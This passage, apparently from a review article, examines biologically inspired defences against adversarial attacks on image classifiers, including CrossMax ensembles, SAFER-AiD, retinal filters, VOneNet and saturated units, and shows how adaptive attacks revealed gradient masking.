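Their network therefore receives several versions of each picture at once. For a 32 × 32 image, the versions are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. The smaller ones are enlarged so that all are the same size, and the versions are stacked as extra colour channels. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour.

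The shifts imitate microsaccades, the involuntary movements that the eyes make even when staring at one point. Microsaccades range from about 2 to 100 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), and the centre of the eye resolves about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest moves the image by at least one "pixel" of the retina. The usual explanation for them is that they stop the image from fading, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan conjecture that they also make vision more robust.

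The second idea has less to do with eyes. The researchers attached a simple classifier to each layer of a 152-layer ResNet and attacked only the final layer's output. When the attack made the last layer mistake a dog for a car, the middle layers still mostly classified it as a dog. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on late layers. Like Luo and colleagues' experiment, this tests whether attacks transfer, but between layers rather than between crops. It does not show what happens when an attacker targets every layer at once.

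To combine the layers' answers, the researchers wanted a rule that one badly fooled layer could not dominate. They called it CrossMax. Take three layers and two classes, with made-up scores:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 3, fooled | 0 | 20 |

The plain averages are 3 for cat and 8 for dog, so averaging gives dog, the fooled layer's answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from its row, which gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest score in each column, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. Finally, it takes a middling value for each class, such as the median. With these three layers, the medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the answer is cat. For many layers of one network, the researchers used the third-highest value.

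They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with a version of AutoAttack designed for networks that use randomness. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input alone gave 41%, combining the layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks gave 72%. The three-network version scored 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. At the time, the best networks on RobustBench scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, but they relied on computationally intensive adversarial training, which this method did not use.

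The results called for caution even before anyone built a stronger attack. The 72% came from 128 images, so its sampling error is about 4 points either way. The paper also lists lower accuracies for the separate stages of AutoAttack, such as 37% on CIFAR-100, compared with the headline 48%. This is probably because the final score comes from running the attacked images through the network again with fresh noise, and some images that were misclassified the first time were then classified correctly.

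### How a stronger attack lowered the scores

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its published code, confirmed that it scored highly against AutoAttack, and then ran two diagnostic checks.

In one experiment, researchers plotted the loss as they moved an image towards a known adversarial example. The loss surface was covered in spikes, so the gradient at any point mostly reflected the nearest spike. When they held the random noise fixed, the surface became much smoother, which showed that the noise was the main cause of the spikes.

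The other check tests the attack. The evaluators replace the network's last layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A reliable attack should then succeed every time. The original evaluation's attack succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

Next they built up an adaptive attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

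| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

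Zhang and colleagues worked around CrossMax by replacing it with an average, computing adversarial images on the altered network, and testing them on the original. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 21 points, more than any other step beyond AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by about 12 points, slightly less than the 13 from switching to PGD with 500 steps. The images computed on the altered network fooled the original more often than images computed on the original itself, the same symptom of gradient masking that RobustBench's evaluators had found in the defence based on differential equations.

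The toy example above suggests why. CrossMax passes on one layer's score for each class, so a small change to most of the other scores doesn't affect the output and produces no gradient. Once the attacker has pushed the selected score far enough, another layer's score replaces it and the attacker has to start on that one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this switching as an advantage. It obstructs an attacker who follows the gradient of CrossMax, but not one who raises the wrong class's score in all the layers together.

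The original evaluation had ordinary flaws. Its standard attack was too short and too poorly averaged for such a noisy network, and it could not work around CrossMax. The original paper considered gradient masking very unlikely, partly because of what successful attacks looked like. Starting from a blank image and pushing it towards "cat", with no limit on the change, produced recognisable cat features, as it often does in adversarially trained networks. The paper hypothesised that a network whose adversarial images look meaningful to people will also be robust. Zhang and colleagues' result counts against this. Many robust networks have gradients that make sense to people, but this network had such gradients and little robustness, as did an earlier defence called ME-Net.

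The starting point for the drop to 11% is 61.8%, not the claimed 72%, which belongs to a combination of three networks that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released. Nobody has shown how this larger combination would fare under the same attack, although it uses the same noise and the same CrossMax rule. The remaining 11 to 14% is still more than the zero that an ordinary network scores. Zhang and colleagues didn't separately attack the multi-resolution input, the part of the design that imitates the eye, so it isn't clear how much of the remainder comes from it.

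### Fort's reply

The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack had exceeded the perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The perturbations had reached about 31/255 by the fourth round and could reach 160/255 after 20, enough to obscure the picture with noise. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes how he found the error in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues accepted the correction and produced the figures in the table with a repaired attack. They now save the attacked images to disk and check them against the limit with a separate program.

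Fort wrote his note in response to the faulty version. With his own adaptive attack, kept within 8/255, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that used all 54 layers he could read out. He reasonably calls this non-trivial robustness. If the figure is close to 20%, it is less than half of what the original paper reported. The accuracy is also well below that of the best adversarially trained network.

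His second, more interesting argument is that some of the successful attacks also fool people. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images with a short list of possible classes. Most people called the attacked house a road and the attacked sea a mountain, as the network had. If he is right, these are more examples of what Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where a network is marked wrong for giving the answer a person would give.

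But two images chosen by the speaker can't establish how often this happens. The audience also had few answers to pick from, and the note describes no control like the flipped perturbations of the 2018 experiment, which would show whether any pattern of that strength caused the same confusion. Zhang and colleagues found that some perturbations in their own attacked images made sense, such as one that gave a cat dog-like features, while others did not. To make this case for the defence, someone would have to show people a random sample of its failures and count how many they share. They would then have to do the same for an adversarially trained network, because ambiguous images would lower its score too.

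### Rebuilding the image from glimpses

SAFER-AiD borrows a third mechanism from biology, called filling in. The brain uses the surrounding image to fill in the blind spot, the part of each retina that has no light receptors. Liu and colleagues suggest that filling in could also replace pixels that an attacker has altered.

One defence divides a 224 × 224 image into 16 squares. At each glimpse, it keeps every pixel in one square and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere. A controller trained by reinforcement learning chooses the squares. After three glimpses, a recurrent network trained only on clean images rebuilds the whole picture, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. With these settings, the system keeps about a third of the pixels, made up of three full squares and about 17% of the rest. Those pixels still carry the adversarial perturbation, so the defence relies on the rebuilding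 network to smooth it out and on the attacker not knowing which pixels the system will keep.

Liu and colleagues attacked the system on ImageNet with 25 steps of Auto-PGD. To give the attack a gradient, they made one version with five hand-picked gaze positions. They also tested the version with the learned controller, but did not pass gradients through the controller.

| Network | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
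|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with SAFER-AiD, fixed gaze | 23.3% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-18 with SAFER-AiD, learned gaze | 28.6% | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 7.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, fast adversarial training | 49.6% | 42.4% | 30.8% |
| ResNet-50 with SAFER-AiD, fixed gaze | 51.3% | 47.7% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 with SAFER-AiD, learned gaze | 55.4% | 51.9% | 40.4% |

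The attack used for the last two rows was only partly adaptive, which makes it less remarkable that a preprocessing step with no adversarial training outperformed adversarial training on the kind of attack adversarial training is designed to resist. The main text mentions no averaging over the random pixels, although the system draws a new selection at every glimpse. Liu and colleagues write that the system inherently defends against gradient-based attacks because it isn't differentiable, which is close to a definition of gradient masking. They acknowledge that their white-box test can't fairly measure what the learned gaze contributes.

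The gap between the two classifiers is also odd. With the same front end, a ResNet-18 keeps 6.2% accuracy and a ResNet-50 keeps 36.5%, at a perturbation budget where both score 0% without it. If the rebuilding step removed the perturbation, both classifiers should benefit.

Liu and colleagues tested the gaze more fairly with attacks that don't use the system's gradients. They computed adversarial images on each of four undefended vision transformers, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tried each set on seven other transformers. SAFER-AiD raised average accuracy by about 10 to 22 points. Random gaze accounted for most of this gain, and the learned gaze added only about 4 points. The attacks didn't take the defence into account, so the gain shows that the system disrupts perturbations aimed at other models.

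They also ran SPSA, which could have resolved the question, as it did for Saccader. At 4/255, six defended networks averaged 56.5% accuracy, against 46.7% without the defence. The undefended average was still 32.7% at 16/255, whereas Elsayed, Kornblith and Le's much longer SPSA runs left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 0.1% at only 2/255. An attack that leaves undefended networks with nearly half their accuracy at 4/255 is too weak to be much of a test of defended ones.

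A better test would use existing techniques to treat the chosen gaze positions as fixed at each step, compute gradients through the rebuilding network, and average those gradients over many random selections of pixels.

### Filters modelled on retinal circuits

The retina also processes light before sending signals to the brain. Many of its output cells compare the centre of a small region with its surroundings, so they respond to contrast and largely ignore overall brightness. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) imitate this with a fixed filter in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*. The filter averages five increasingly blurred copies of the image and subtracts the result from the original, pixel by pixel. It can then set the smallest values to zero.

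The robustness in their title refers to darkness and bad weather. They trained networks to label the parts of daytime street scenes, then tested them on scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The main experiments include no adversarial attack. The filter helped at night. Across all the adverse conditions together, it raised one older network's score from 23.6 to as much as 34.6 (where 100 is perfect overlap with the correct regions), but it lowered the strongest network's score from 72.0 to 68.4 at best.

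There is little reason to expect this filter to protect against attackers. It removes gradual changes across the image and keeps sharp ones, which is the opposite of what foveal blur does. An even shift of 8 in every pixel disappears, while a checkerboard of +8 and −8 passes through at about 97% of its strength. Zeroing the small values might block some perturbations on smooth surfaces such as sky, but perturbations large enough to push values over the threshold would still get through.

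Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, model a different circuit and do test it with attacks. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. In the model, each pixel drives one light receptor, whose voltage V_i follows

c · dV_i/dt = −g_L(V_i − E_L) + Σ g_gap(V_j − V_i) + I_i

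Here I_i is the current from the pixel, c is the cell's capacitance, and the g_L term represents voltage leaking back towards a resting level E_L. The sum represents current flowing in from neighbouring cells j with higher voltages, which blurs the image. For example, if every cell has four neighbours and g_gap equals g_L, the settled response to a checkerboard is one-ninth as strong as the response to a uniform shift of the same size. The researchers simulate 300 milliseconds of this process for each image and pass each cell's largest voltage to a standard network.

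With the filter, three networks kept 56–71% accuracy under the one-step sign attack and 44–68% under PGD. With two simple preprocessing defences, JPEG compression and rounding of pixel values, accuracy fell to about 20% and 10%. When the researchers also trained the networks on images with random black and white specks, accuracy under PGD reached 83.1% for a ResNet-50 and 85.0% for an Inception network, close to the roughly 89% that unattacked networks score.

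Those two networks did worse under the weaker one-step attack, which left them with 75.7% and 79.4% accuracy. PGD can take the same step and then improve on it, so a properly working PGD attack should never be this much weaker. Vuyyuru and colleagues had run this comparison as a check for gradient masking and passed it.

Yue and colleagues' own results nearly confirm the diagnosis. They rewrote the filter as a differentiable recurrent network and found that its advantages disappear if gradients can pass through it during training, because attackers can then use those gradients. They relate this to the cortex sending no feedback to the retina, which they suggest may keep the early filter stable. But the filter has no parameters to learn, and passing gradients into it shouldn't alter the weights of the network behind it, so the main change is in what an attacker can compute. The lack of feedback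 wouldn't protect a real eye either, since an attacker with a good enough model of the eye could calculate the gradients from that model.

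## Front ends modelled on the primary visual cortex

V1, the primary visual cortex, is the next stage after the retina and its relay in the thalamus. Neuroscientists have studied it more closely than any other visual area in primates, so engineers can put a fairly detailed model of it in front of a classifier. The best-known example is VOneNet, a family of networks that Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They expected a V1 front end to help because, among existing networks, those that best predicted the activity of V1 neurons were also the hardest to fool.

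### Networks that predict V1 and resist attack

The researchers compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet. Three were adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and the other 27 were mostly standard designs such as AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet. To measure how closely each network resembled V1, they used recordings of 102 macaque neurons responding to 450 images of textures and noise. They fitted a linear model that predicted each neuron's responses from the network's internal activity, then measured how much of the variation in those responses the model explained on images left out of the fit.

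They also attacked each network with PGD under three different norms. The maximum-norm budget was 1/1020, or a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy under attack correlated strongly with the V1 score (r = 0.85). Without the adversarially trained networks, which had the highest values on both measures, the correlation was 0.73, so the V1 score still accounted for about half of the variation in robustness. Quadrupling the budget hardly changed the correlation across all the networks (r = 0.82).

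The correlation doesn't show which property causes the other. Adversarial training uses no recordings from brains, yet the adversarially trained networks explained V1 better than any of the others. Robustness may therefore make a network more like V1, as the title of a separate study, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, suggests. VOneNet is built to resemble V1, so measuring its robustness tests the opposite direction, whether resembling V1 makes a network more robust.

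### How the model of V1 works

A VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1, called the VOneBlock. Engineers then train the remaining layers in the usual way, without adversarial images. The VOneBlock processes an image in three steps.

**Gabor filters.** Each filter looks for stripes of one angle and width in one colour channel. If u measures distance across the stripes and v distance along them, the filter's weight at each point is proportional to

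exp[−½(u²/σ_u² + v²/σ_v²)] · cos(2πfu + φ)

The cosine makes the stripes, f sets how fine they are, and φ sets where they start. The exponential fades them out over distances σ_u and σ_v. The researchers drew the filters' angles, frequencies and sizes at random from distributions measured in primate V1, whereas an ordinary network learns its first filters from data. The standard version has 512 filters, each applied at 56 × 56 positions.

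Half of the filters feed model simple cells, which pass on positive responses and turn negative ones into zero. The other half feed complex cells, each of which combines two filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. If the two filters' responses are c₁ and c₂, the complex cell's output is √((c₁² + c₂²)/2). This lets it detect stripes regardless of their exact position. For example, if a striped pattern gives c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 0, moving it sideways by half a cycle changes c₁ to −3. A simple cell that uses the first filter then drops from 3 to 0, while the complex cell stays at about 2.1.

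**Noise.** The VOneBlock imitates the variability of V1 spike counts, whose variance is close to their mean, with random noise that is always on, during training and afterwards. It first converts each response z into an expected number of spikes in 25 milliseconds, then adds noise with that variance, and finally converts the result back. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, give the formula with the default constants from the VOneNet code:

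noisy response = z + N(0, 0.35z + 0.07)/0.35

N(0, s) is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s. A unit with z = 1 has an expected count of 0.42 spikes, so the noise has a standard deviation of √0.42, or 0.65 spikes, which becomes 1.85 after the conversion back.

| Response z | Expected spikes | Standard deviation in spikes | Standard deviation of the noisy response |
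|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 1.21 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.89 | 5.40 |

The noise grows with the response, but more slowly. It is nearly twice the signal at z = 1 and about half the signal at z = 10. The later layers can still recognise objects because they combine the outputs of many units, whose noise is independent.

Spike counts in real neurons are whole numbers, so sampling them would have blocked the gradient and made the network look more robust than it was. Normally distributed noise avoids this problem because each noisy response is the mean response plus a random number times the standard deviation, and an attacker can differentiate that expression.

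### Gains at very small budgets

Dapello, Marques and colleagues attacked their networks through the whole VOneBlock, averaging the gradient over ten noise samples at each step. The table gives ImageNet accuracy. "Attacked" is the average accuracy under six PGD attacks, and "corrupted" is the average under 15 common kinds of image damage, such as blur, static and snow.

| Network | Clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
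|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 with the VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained with adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

The VOneBlock raised accuracy under attack by almost 35 percentage points, nearly matching adversarial training without its extra computation. It improved accuracy on corrupted images much less. The paper's claim that the VOneNet outperforms the best existing defences rests on the average of these two accuracies, which was 45.6% for the VOneNet and 42.3% for the adversarially trained network.

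However, the budgets were very small. Under the maximum norm they were 1/1020 and 1/255, while RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet. The larger L2 budget was 0.6, less than the change needed to turn one pixel from black to white. Under attacks this weak, the network with the higher clean accuracy has an advantage. The attacks lowered accuracy by about 10 points for the adversarially trained network and about 21 for the VOneNet, but the VOneNet had started 9 points higher. A network adversarially trained for a budget of 1/255 would have been a fairer comparison, since that training would probably have reduced clean accuracy less. At 4/255, the VOneNet's accuracy was close to chance.

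A NeurIPS reviewer of *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020) questioned the attacks even at these budgets. The reviewer noted that the researchers had used only PGD, with small steps that could get stuck, and that ten samples might be too few for units averaging about 0.3 spikes. In response, the researchers ran further checks on 500 images at a budget of 1/255. Averaging over 128 samples and using a better step size lowered the VOneNet's accuracy from about 29% to 26%, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Running up to 1,000 steps made little further difference. The reviewer remained somewhat sceptical but supported publication. The VOneNet does seem to resist tiny perturbations, but it is harder to explain why.

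### Which parts of the VOneBlock matter

The researchers trained six altered versions of the VOneNet, each with one feature of the V1 model removed or changed. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the full version.

| Alteration | Clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn evenly, not from V1 data | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| No filters for fine stripes | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
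| No filters for coarse stripes | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| No noise | +2.6 | −30.6 | +1.5 |

Removing the noise eliminated most of the benefit, leaving accuracy under attack at 20.5%, about 4 points above the ordinary ResNet-50. Removing the filters for fine stripes also lowered accuracy under attack, whereas the designers of foveal blur had hoped that ignoring fine detail would help a network resist attacks.

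The noise also needed suitable filters. Adding equally strong noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the VOneNet's combined improvement on attacked and corrupted images.

Noise can defend a network by obscuring the gradient from an attacker, or by pushing the later layers during training to rely on patterns that survive the noise. To separate these effects, the researchers trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off for the attack and the scoring. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. Its gradients were exact with the noise off, so noisy gradients can't explain that part of the gain.

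These results also weaken the original correlation as an explanation. VOneNets with and without noise explained V1 responses about equally well, although their accuracy under attack differed by 30 points. The V1 score measures how well a network predicts a neuron's typical response to each image. Zero-mean noise hardly changes that prediction, so a network can get a high V1 score and still be easy to fool.

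### A test at the standard CIFAR-10 budget

Su and Kempe tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 at RobustBench's budget of 8/255. They put it in front of a small convolutional network and compared the result with an adversarially trained network of similar size. Their PGD attack took 20 steps and averaged the gradient over ten samples of the noise. They also ran the version of AutoAttack designed for networks that use randomness.

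| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with neural noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters with neural noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets with uniform noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

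Under PGD, accuracy was 9.5% with the VOneBlock and 31.5% with adversarial training. Su and Kempe call the VOneBlock's robustness slight but genuine, because the same small network without it scored zero. They attribute the much closer results in the original paper to attacks 1/16 as strong as the standard. That ratio matches the smaller of the original paper's perturbation budgets, 1/1020, since the ImageNet standard is 4/255. The larger budget, 1/255, was a quarter of the ImageNet standard and an eighth of the budget in this test.

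The new test changed the images and the network as well as the perturbation budget, so it doesn't measure how robust the original VOneNet would be at 8/255. But the original network's accuracy on ImageNet was already near chance at 4/255, which suggests that it wouldn't be robust at 8/255 either.

Su and Kempe also tried simpler forms of noise in the VOneBlock. Noise of the same strength in every unit left essentially no accuracy under PGD, and they concluded that the biological form, which grows with the response, seemed indispensable. But their uniform noise was also much weaker, with a standard deviation of at most 0.35, while the neural noise has a standard deviation of 0.76 even in a unit that isn't responding. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the noise's form from the effect of its strength.

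A later experiment by some of VOneNet's creators did approximately match the strength of the noise. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) gave every unit of a VOneNet the same amount of noise, scaled to the average response of the whole block. On ImageNet, this network was only marginally less robust than the original.

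The strength of the noise may also matter in the test with random filters. The network with random filters kept about 10 points more clean accuracy than the one with the VOneBlock, which suggests that its noise was weaker relative to its signals.

### Why AutoAttack gave noisy networks higher scores

AutoAttack should normally give a lower score than plain PGD, because it includes stronger versions of PGD. It did so for the networks without noise and for the adversarially trained one, but it gave a higher score for every network with noise. Judged by AutoAttack alone, the VOneBlock would seem slightly better than adversarial training, at 27.6% against 26.2%.

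Su and Kempe don't explain the reversal, but noise can interfere with AutoAttack in at least two ways. First, AutoAttack stops working on an image once the network mislabels a version of it, but the network may label that same version correctly under fresh noise, as probably happened with the multi-resolution defence. If the network labels an image correctly on 70% of runs, an attack that checks ten times has a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake, even if it has hardly weakened the network's answer. Plain PGD usually continues through all its steps, raising the average loss further. Second, AutoAttack's versions of PGD set their step size by checking whether the loss has risen, and noise can make that check give the wrong result.

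Whatever the cause, both scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower one is the better estimate. The fairest comparison uses the lowest score for each network, which is 9.5% for the VOneBlock and 26.2% for adversarial training, though the true figures may be lower. Because of such problems with gradients, a later comparison of 144 models left out the VOne networks.

### Wavelets in place of V1 filters

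Su and Kempe proposed replacing the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, a fixed series of filters from signal processing that describes an image at several scales. Unlike the VOneBlock, it uses no measurements from monkeys. They added noise of equal strength to every output and tuned only that strength.

Under PGD, the best wavelet network kept 24.8% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for the VOneBlock. This supports the title's claim that wavelets "beat monkeys", at least for the default VOneBlock. But the wavelet network's AutoAttack score of 39.9% is no more reliable than the VOneBlock's 27.6%. Judged by each network's lowest score, the wavelet network was slightly less robust than an adversarially trained one, and its clean accuracy was 12 percentage points lower.

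The PGD attack was also fairly light for a noisy network. A much longer attack lowered the multi-resolution defence's score, so 24.8% can't be taken as the wavelet network's true robustness without a similarly long attack.

### How noise hides a perturbation

Dapello, Feather and colleagues studied what the noise does inside a network. Without noise, even a tiny perturbation produces a distinct response. The noise spreads the possible responses to each image into a cloud. If an attack moves the cloud by less than its width, many responses to the attacked image could also have come from the clean one, so the later layers can't reliably tell the two images apart.

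Suppose an attack raises the response of the unit with z = 1 and noise of 1.85 by 0.5. An observer who sees one noisy response can tell whether it came from the clean or the attacked image only about 55% of the time. But if the attack moves 100 such units by 0.5 each, an observer who adds up their responses can be right about 91% of the time. Noise therefore protects a network best when an attack can't push many units in a consistent direction.

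In the original VOneNet experiments, networks with 64 or 128 filters resisted attack better than those with more, although the larger ones did better on clean and corrupted images. This may be because more filters give the later layers more independent noisy signals to average, so less of the noise remains to mask the attack.

To measure the overlap in real networks, Dapello, Feather and colleagues generated many noisy responses to the clean and attacked versions of each image. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups and tested it on held-out responses. The classifier made many mistakes at small attack budgets and fewer as the budget grew, in line with the fall in the network's accuracy.

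The researchers used a one-step attack from random starting points to get a variety of perturbations, and stronger attacks might have moved the responses further. A linear classifier may also fail to separate the two groups because it has too few examples or because the difference between them is not linear, so its mistakes don't prove that the groups overlap.

Adversarially trained networks and VOneNets achieve robustness in different ways, even though both predict V1 responses well. In an adversarially trained network, the responses to slightly perturbed versions of an image stayed close together from layer to layer, whereas in the VOneNets they spread out, as they did in an ordinary network, and the noise masked the spread.

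More noise hides larger perturbations, but it also makes different objects harder to tell apart. In Su and Kempe's wavelet networks, clean accuracy fell from 56.3% to 36.0% as the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.35. Accuracy under PGD rose from 20.7% to a peak of 24.8% at 0.2, then fell to 23.0% as further noise destroyed more useful information than it protected.

The benefit extends beyond V1 and even beyond vision. Dapello, Feather and colleagues added noise to the output of a simulated inner ear in a network that recognises spoken words. An intermediate amount worked best, making the network almost as robust as an adversarially trained one. Adding noise only during training also helped, as it had in the VOneNet.

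### Whether the filters have to match biology

If the noise provides most of the benefit, any suitable filters might work as well as those based on measurements in monkeys. In the original experiments, sampling the filters' properties uniformly instead of from V1 data made no measurable difference to accuracy under attack. It lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 percentage points, a relative drop of about 3%.

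Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, found a larger difference on corrupted images. They put a VOneBlock without noise in front of a ResNet-18, which they trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With filters that followed the V1 distributions, accuracy on corrupted images was 7.85% higher, in relative terms, than an ordinary ResNet-18's. Drawing the filters evenly instead lowered accuracy by 8.72%, which cancelled the gain. The biological version was better on all 15 types of corruption.

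The likely reason is that the properties of V1 neurons are correlated. Filters tuned to fine stripes are usually large enough to span several stripes. Drawing fineness and size independently creates filters that are tuned to fine stripes but too small to span many, and these respond very strongly. Such filters had a large influence on later layers in the evenly drawn version and were almost absent from the biological version. Testing a version with evenly drawn properties but without these filters would show whether avoiding them is enough. The experiment compared only two ways of choosing filters, so "necessary" in the title is too strong until someone runs that test.

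*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that adding the VOneBlock, a model of V1, to an AlexNet trained partly on blurred images did not significantly change how well the network recognised images with fine or coarse detail filtered out.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds the stages before V1. Its RetinaBlock imitates the retina and the relay in the thalamus. The block measures each point relative to the average brightness around it, applies filters that compare the centre of a small region with its surroundings, and in one pathway divides by the local contrast. The researchers tested this block alone (RetinaNet), the VOneBlock alone, and both in sequence (EVNet), again on Tiny ImageNet and without neural noise.

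| Front end | Gain on corrupted images with ResNet-18 | Gain with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model (VOneNet) | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina and thalamus (RetinaNet) | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both (EVNet) | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The gains are relative, so an 18.1% gain would raise an accuracy of 25% to about 29.5%. The combined front end also lost 3 to 4% of the ordinary network's clean accuracy. The first stage seems to make the network less sensitive to brightness and contrast, and the second seems to make it less sensitive to small shifts in position. But with both networks, the retinal model alone did better than the V1 model, so a front end doesn't need V1's striped filters to help with corrupted images.

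Neither Barbulescu and colleagues nor Piper and colleagues tested their networks against adversarial attacks, so their evidence for the value of biological detail is limited to fog, blur and static. Those gains may not carry over to attacks. In the original VOneNet, removing the noise slightly improved accuracy on corrupted images but cut accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 20.5%. Both later studies left out that noise. Testing whether an EVNet resists attacks better than a VOneNet would require putting the same amount of noise in both and attacking them at 4/255, with gradients averaged over enough samples that adding more no longer lowers accuracy.

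## Feedback, sparse codes and saturating units

A VOneNet changes only the first block of a network. Other researchers have imitated the brain deeper in the network, by making units switch sharply on or off, making them compete, or sending signals back from later layers to earlier ones. All of these changes can also cause gradient masking.

### Units that are fully on or fully off

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on units that add up many small changes. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, argued that real neurons avoid this. A neuron receives its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, and active channels in those fibres allow only about 10 to 100 inputs to add up linearly. Many parts of the dendrites are far below or far above a threshold, where a small change in voltage has little effect.

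Nayebi and Ganguli did not simulate dendrites. They trained ordinary units to act like switches by adding a penalty to the training loss. A sigmoid unit turns its total input h into an output σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which lies between 0 and 1. For these units the penalty is

λ Σ σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), summed over every unit in every layer

Each term is the slope of the unit's response. The slope is 0.25 at h = 0 and almost zero when the unit is saturated, meaning fully on or fully off.

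They tested the networks on MNIST digits with the one-step sign attack at a budget of 0.25. A saturated convolutional network got 98.45% of the attacked digits right, compared with 5.62% for an ordinary one and 83.83% for one trained on one-step adversarial images. Attacks with many steps mostly failed too. In one case, 30 million steps could not make a sigmoid network call a 3 a 7. That result looks like a warning sign, because the attack had no limit on how far it could change the image and could have turned it into a real 7.

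In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own saturated networks and looked at the gradients. In a sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient values were exactly zero, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every value was zero, so the sign attack left those images unchanged.

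For example, a hypothetical unit receives 100 grey pixels, each with a weight of +2 or −2, and its total input for one image is 20. Its output is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, so the computed slope is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. But an attacker who moves each pixel by 0.25 in the right direction lowers the total by 100 × 2 × 0.25 = 50, to −30. This switches the unit off, so the zero slope doesn't make it any harder to flip.

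Brendel and Bethge recovered the gradient by scaling down the input to the sigmoids. Multiplying the example's total by 0.1 gives σ(2) = 0.88 and a usable slope of 0.105, and the sign of each pixel's gradient stays the same. They computed the perturbation with the scaled network and applied it to the original network.

| Saturated network | Clean | Sign attack | Sign attack with rescaled gradients |
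|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU units | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

ReLU units set negative inputs to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The numerical problem in that network was in the final probabilities, so they rescaled the last layer instead. They did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code and could not be sure that the original networks would fail in the same way.

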